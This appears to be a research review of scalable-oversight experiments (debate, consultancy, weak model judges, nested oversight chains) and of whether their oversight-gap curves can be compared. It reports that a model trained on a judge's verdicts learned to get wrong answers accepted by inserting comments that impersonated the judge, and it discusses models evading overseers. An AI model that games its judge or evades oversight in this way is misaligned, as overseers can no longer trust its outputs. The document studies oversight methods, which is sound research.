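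None of these studies shows how much each explanation contributes. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 had the same starting accuracy and no assigned beliefs, so the difference between them must come from something else, perhaps how carefully they check an argument. People and models differ in all these ways at once.

### A matched test

A fairer test would match people and models on their accuracy before the debate and then give them the same transcripts. If their accuracy still differed afterward, the cause would have to be something other than how often they already knew the answer.

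Experimenters should match human and model judges through their choice of questions and judges, without instructing models to believe falsehoods. They could write new stories, or use discoveries made after the models' training, so that neither group knows the answers. Matching only the overall average isn't enough, because some questions are harder for models than for people with the same total score. The groups should start with equal scores on each topic, and ideally with similar confidence.

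Short tests are a poor way to match human and model judges. On 20 two-choice questions, a judge who guesses will typically score within about 11 percentage points of 50%, so a person and a model may get equal scores partly by luck. Experimenters should select judges on one set of questions and measure their starting accuracy on another. Some judges in each group should also answer twice without reading a debate, since people may change their minds just because someone asks again.

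Experimenters should fix the transcripts in advance, swap the order of the debaters for half of the judges, and include critics both better and worse than the judges at spotting wrong answers. They could then test whether the critic's advantage predicts the gain for people, as it seems to for models. They could also ask judges to write down what they checked, to find out whether people check less once a critic has spoken, as gpt-oss-20B does.

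The main difficulty is the number of people needed. If debate brings one group to 60% and the other to 70%, each group needs about 350 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly four times the 92 behind Carro and colleagues' main result. Showing that the groups are practically the same would take more, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. At the 11 minutes per task that Rahman and colleagues' participants needed, 350 human judgments would take about 64 hours. That is well within reach of a debate study, since Khan and colleagues paid for more than a thousand.

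## Can gap curves from different studies be compared?

Two oversight curves can share a chart only if both studies define the gap and success the same way. So far, studies have defined both in many ways. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had weaker models judge a stronger one on nine sets of questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, trained a model on a weaker judge's verdicts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) also trained models on a judge's verdicts, but in eleven of its twelve combinations of model and judge, the judge was at least as large as the model. The table compares these three studies with eight others.

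| Study | How the gap arose | Judges | Unit of the gap | Outcome | Chance level | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (one turn) | Time limit | People | Seconds | Accuracy | 50% | Stories |
| Bowman and colleagues | Time limit or unfamiliar subjects | People | Percentage correct | Accuracy | 25% | Stories, exam questions |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden text | People | None | Accuracy, confidence score | 50% | Stories |
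| Khan and colleagues | Hidden text | People, models | None | Accuracy | 50% | Stories |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Weaker judges, sometimes also a hidden text | Four models | None | Accuracy | 50% | Nine question sets |
| Engels and colleagues | Judges and opponents of many strengths | Models | Chatbot Arena points | Share of games won | 50% in Debate, other values elsewhere | Four games |
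| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Weaker judges | Five models | Solve rate, critic's advantage | Macro-F1 | Depends on the share of right solutions | Code, puzzles |
| *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* | Weaker judges | Three models | Tier | Accuracy | 50% between the experts' two answers | Expert-level exams |
| Carro and colleagues | Non-experts, lower-ranked models | People, eight models | Leaderboard rank | Accuracy | 50% | Claims about technology |
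| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Smaller judge, sometimes without reasoning | One model | None | Correlation of verdicts with the truth | 0 | Competition mathematics |
| Wang | Judges of many sizes | Eight models | Size ratio, difference in log-odds | Training steps until the judge is fooled | None | School mathematics |

Four of the eleven studies put no number on the gap, and two more only rank their judges.

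### Hidden texts and weaker judges

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, who took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a QuALITY story. The judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal, and could ask questions until ready to decide. Because the stories were fiction, judges had almost no other basis for choosing an answer, and in 91% of debates they began 45% to 55% confident in each one.

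Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies with a human consultant. The researchers estimate that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, since some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. When GPT-4 took the place of the people arguing, judges scored 78% after debates and 80% after consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

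Michael and colleagues call this a "limited notion of expertise gap", because the debaters' main advantage was access to the text. The human debaters argued better than GPT-4, so the gap between debaters and judge was wider with humans. Judges were right 84% of the time after human debates and 78% after GPT-4 debates, but after consultancy they were right 74% of the time with humans and 80% with GPT-4. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, and GPT-4 only 13%. The differences between human and AI debate and between human and AI consultancy aren't statistically significant, but if the pattern is real, widening the gap can make debate work better. This can't happen under the Elo formula, where a stronger opponent always lowers the judge's chance of success. A study that varies the debaters and one that varies the judges could therefore find curves that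 slope in opposite directions, even on the same task.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of gap in one study. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In five others, the judge could see everything the debaters could, so a weaker judge was at a disadvantage only in knowledge and reasoning. The ninth set used images, and only Pro 1.5 could judge it. The researchers compared each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without the article.

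| Judge | Effect of debate, article hidden | Effect of debate, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No gain | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

In the last row, the judge and the debaters are the same model, so any rating of general ability would put the gap at zero. Debate helped that judge when the article was hidden and hurt it when nothing was hidden, so one number for the gap can't account for both results. The right-hand column suggests that debate helps most at intermediate gaps, a pattern that would hold whatever unit the gap is measured in. But only GPT-3.5 clearly gained, and a p-value of 0.037 among many comparisons is weak evidence for a peak.

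Every judge did best when it could read the article. Hiding a text is convenient for experimenters because they can remove the gap by showing the judge the text, but they can't give a judge a superhuman model's reasoning ability.

### Gaps that move

When experimenters hide a text, the gap shrinks during the session because every quotation shows the judge part of the hidden text. Debates between people revealed 3.5% of the story on average and consultancies between people revealed 5.8%, so the two methods started with the same gap but ended with different ones. With unlimited rounds, the debaters could have revealed the whole story, so Michael and colleagues deducted a little from the judge's score for each extra round.

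The gap also changes as the overseen model learns. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model gets a reward whenever a judge model accepts its answer. The model can learn to exploit any blind spots the judge has, which is called reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that and soon passed it, so the gap changed sign during the experiment.

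Without a critic, the trained model learned to get wrong answers accepted, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. In the debate version, where the same model also learned to criticise solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up much longer. Training with an answer key instead of a judge gave 77.3%.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The trained model fooled this judge sooner, but a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With that extra turn, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no reply. The researchers don't report how many problems the weakened judge could solve, so it's unclear how much of the judge's lost ability the extra turn made up for.

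We can't assume that removing the reasoning lowers accuracy by the same amount in other experiments either. In the 2024 study, asking judges to reason in writing before their verdict usually made no difference or made them less accurate, and cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. The judges were older models, which may have been worse at reasoning in writing. If so, the effect of removing the reasoning depends on the judge.

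Wang did put a number on the gap. The judge's skill was its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The overseen model's skill was its accuracy on the problems. Wang converted both to log-odds and subtracted:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

The size of the gap does not determine how long a judge keeps rejecting wrong answers. A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead of the model. The gap is 2.4 between a judge with an AUC of 0.844 and a model with 33% accuracy, but only 1.5 between a judge with an AUC of 0.873 and a model with 61% accuracy. Yet the first judge's rate of rejecting wrong answers halved after about 26 training steps, while the second judge's halved after about 90.

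A second pair of combinations that Wang had chosen in advance gave a similar result. Wang warns that twelve combinations are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own quality. Matching judges on AUC wasn't enough either. Two judges from different model families had AUCs of about 0.70 for the same overseen model, but one lost 30% of its rejections after 18 steps and the other after 34. The formula also subtracts skill at solving from skill at checking, which are different abilities even though log-odds put them in the same unit.

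### What counts as success

Whether judges beat guessing can depend on the outcome measured. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the logarithm (base 2) of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says "50-50" immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. All four conditions beat guessing on accuracy, but only debate between people does on this score. This is partly because the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a judge who gives the right answer a 1% chance loses 6.6 points.

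Kenton and colleagues (2026) used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for random ones:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ mean the same as in the F1 score, and $TN$ is the number of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. Suppose a judge always accepts 90% of right solutions and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If half of the solutions are right, its accuracy is 80% and its MCC is 0.61. If 90% are right, its accuracy rises to 88% while its MCC falls to 0.49. The judge hasn't changed, but it would appear to improve on a chart of accuracy and get worse on a chart of MCC. Converting one measure into the other requires the counts of all four kinds of verdict.

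Chance levels can also be hard to identify. In one version of the 2024 experiment, the consultant could choose which answer to defend. It chose the right one for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of those with images. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would get those same scores, but would get only 50% if the experimenters assigned the sides.

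*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* has a subtler version of this problem. Two strong models answered expert-level exam questions, and the researchers kept 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the premise or step that caused their disagreement, and either could switch answers. The judges' average accuracy was 19.6% without help, 49.2% after debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution.

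A judge who picked one of the two experts' answers at random would score 50%, so debate's gain of almost 30 percentage points is less impressive than it seems. A judge who always sided with the stronger expert would score 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution, although disagreement resolution beat that with one of the two pairs of experts. The judge also had little to decide, since the experts ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. A curve of success against judge ability would therefore be nearly flat. A flat curve would be good news if the experts were honest, as the researchers assume, but it couldn't be compared with a curve from Engels and colleagues, whose overseen models try to defeat the judge.

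This study assigns judges to tiers by their unaided accuracy on each set of questions. A model can change tier from one set to the next, so "the weakest tier" doesn't identify a particular judge that another experimenter could recruit. With the first pair of experts, GPT-4o-mini ranked below Gemma-3-4B on two sets and above it on the third. On GPQA's science questions, the two models scored 24.6% and 26.2%, a difference of two questions out of 126.

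### The same 400 points in four games

Engels and colleagues come closest to holding everything but the game fixed, using the same general ratings, rating formula and method of calculation for four games. At a gap of 400 points in general rating, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A shared unit evidently doesn't make success rates agree, because each game has its own conversion from general to task ratings.

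These percentages don't describe one judge facing one much stronger model. They describe nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of a still stronger one. The steps divide the general gap equally, and every step must succeed, so the chance of success for a chain of $n$ steps is the product

$$P(n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

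In the earlier example, the final model is 500 general points and 300 task points ahead of the first judge. A direct match succeeds 15% of the time, and the best chain succeeds 18% of the time. That chain has two steps, and each succeeds 43% of the time. With three steps, each succeeds 55% of the time, but the whole chain succeeds only 16% of the time, because adding a step makes each match easier but also adds another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues tried every length from 1 to 20 steps and kept the best one for each game and gap.

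The estimates therefore assume that overseers know the best length, that the fitted lines continue without a ceiling, and that one step's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The last assumption is doubtful, since a model that evades its overseer would then supervise the next model. The 51.7% also isn't comparable to the 84% from debates between people, because the 84% is for a single judgment made without access to the text.

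Guessing makes the four figures even harder to compare. A single guess in Debate succeeds half the time. The correction for guessing depends on how many steps the best chain has, which can't be determined from the success rate alone. If the chain has one step, correcting Debate's 51.7% leaves about 3%, and Debate falls from first place to last. If it has two steps that each succeed about 72% of the time, the corrected figure is about 19%.

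Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win the other games. That is doubtful for Mafia, where villagers who voted at random would catch the Mafia player in more than a third of games, and in both games of a two-game chain roughly 14% to 22% of the time. The estimated success rate of 13.5% is no better than random voting.

### Linking two scales with anchors

Test designers have a standard way to compare scores from different exams, which is to have some people take both. These people serve as anchors. Suppose two judges have ratings of 0 and 200 in study A, and of 50 and 150 in study B. A gap of 100 points in B corresponds to 200 in A, and a rating of 50 in B corresponds to 0 in A, so the conversion is

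$$A = 2\,(B - 50)$$

A straight line always fits two anchors perfectly, so checking the conversion requires a third judge. If this judge is rated 175 in B and 300 in A, the conversion predicts $2 \times 125 = 250$ in A, which is 50 points too low.

A miss of 50 points could easily be chance if each of the six ratings has a margin of error of 20 points, because the miss then has a margin of about 72. The margin is this large because the conversion doubles every error in B and the third judge lies outside the range of the two anchors. A third judge halfway between them would reduce it to about 55. In the original example, each rating would need a margin below 14 points to show that a 50-point miss is real. For a human judge who is right 64% of the time, that takes about 2,600 judgments per study.

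If the anchors are models and the third judge is a person, a real miss may mean that the conversion works for models but not for people. Experimenters need several human anchors to find out, because one unusual person could also cause a single miss.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how well such links work for AI benchmarks. Across seven systems with results on both versions of METR's time horizons, the slope between the versions was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Doubling the horizon on the old version thus corresponds to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new one. Across six systems with results on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was about 1 in log-odds, 1.3 in percentage points and 2 in logarithms of the score, so the form of the conversion depends on the unit. Costa calculates that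 reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems.

Oversight studies have few judges in common. Gemma-3-4B is one, and its scores show how little a single shared judge can do to link two studies' scales. After a debate, it was right 47.5% of the time in Carro and colleagues' study and 50.0% on the GPQA questions in the disagreement-resolution study, with the first pair of experts. It had started at 72.3% in the former and 26.2% in the latter, so debate seems to have badly misled it in one study and helped it in the other. The final scores are similar, and both are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

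Experience with school tests suggests that we shouldn't expect too much from links between studies. In the late 1990s, the US Congress asked the National Research Council whether a single scale could connect the country's state and commercial school tests. The council concluded that this was "not feasible", and that even two tests could be linked only under limited conditions. The council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) reserves the strictest kind of link, equating, for versions of one test built to the same plan and given under the same conditions. When two tests measure different things, the only possible link is projection, which predicts one score from the other. Projection works in only one direction, because the formula for predicting A from B isn't the reverse of the formula for predicting B from A. Linking a debate study to a code review study would be a projection at best.

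A link can also vary between groups and go out of date. A link from North Carolina's state mathematics test to the national one needed separate adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. In the 1970s, researchers linked eight reading tests in a study that involved some 200,000 pupils in one phase alone. The results were obsolete by the time they were published, mainly because the tests had changed. Links between oversight studies could go out of date much faster, because companies replace their models every few months.

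One advantage of models as anchors is that they can take every test, whereas people get tired and rarely can. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) had every model answer every question, so the models linked separate sets of questions to one scale. Experimenters could likewise have twenty or thirty models read the stored transcripts from two debate studies. Downloadable models make the best anchors because nobody can withdraw or quietly change them. Transcripts about QuALITY stories would be a poor choice because many of the stories are online and a model may remember them from training.

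### What can be compared now

The direction of results can already be compared across studies. When experimenters assigned the consultant's side, debate beat consultancy in Michael and colleagues' human debates, in Khan and colleagues' study, and across the tasks in the 2024 study. GPT-4's debates in Michael and colleagues' study are an exception. The results are still evidence that a dishonest expert does less damage when an able opponent is present, though the studies can't be combined into one estimate of how much less.

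The smallest model judges also tend not to benefit from debate. Gemma 7B in the 2024 study, Gemma-3-4B in Carro and colleagues' study, and Qwen3-4B in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* either gained nothing or got worse. A model may be too weak to judge a debate, but nobody can say where that threshold lies, because no scale covers all three judges and the tasks were different. The threshold also doesn't carry over to people, who improved in a study where a small model got worse.

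Rankings within one task are also sound if the margins of error are small enough and the judges worked under the same conditions. If judge A catches more flaws than judge B in the same set of transcripts, A is the better judge of those transcripts regardless of the unit of measurement.

Slopes can't be compared without a tested link between the studies' rating scales. With the conversion above, a curve that falls by 10 percentage points per 100 rating points in study A falls by 20 per 100 in study B, even though it describes the same judges. If oversight appears "twice as fragile" in one study, the difference could be entirely due to the scale.

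A pooled curve would be worse, because it would mix these differences in scale with differences in task and type of gap. Michael and colleagues' judges knew nothing about the story and reached 84%, while Carro and colleagues' human judges had at least heard of some of the topics and reached 57.6%. A line fitted through both results would suggest that oversight improves as the judge knows less. Michael and colleagues' judges more likely did better because quotations can settle a question about a story, and because most of them were practised debaters.

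### What a study should report

Most of what a later study would need in order to link to an earlier one is information that researchers already have when they publish:

- The score of every judge without help, on the same questions as in the main experiment, and the overseen model's scores at both answering those questions and checking answers to them.
- Every individual verdict, with the question, the right answer and the judge's confidence, so that others can calculate accuracy, MCC or a rating as they need.
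- The scores of a judge who guesses, one who accepts everything and one who always sides with the stronger expert.
- The conditions of judging. For people, these are the time allowed, the time used, their training and their pay. For models, they are the exact version, the prompt, and any limits on reasoning or length.
- The rules for selecting questions and judges, with the results of any judges the researchers excluded.
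- Complete transcripts, so that new judges can read the same debates.
- The success rate of each single step, if the headline figure describes a chain of overseers.
- Results for a panel of shared judges spread across the whole range of ability. Three are the minimum for testing a link, and Costa's calculation suggests aiming for two dozen or more. Several should be people, working under the same time limit in both studies.
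- The largest error that would still leave the link useful, fixed before anyone collects the data. An error of 50 points may not matter for choosing between a very weak judge and a very strong one, but it would be far too large for locating the point where oversight starts to fail.
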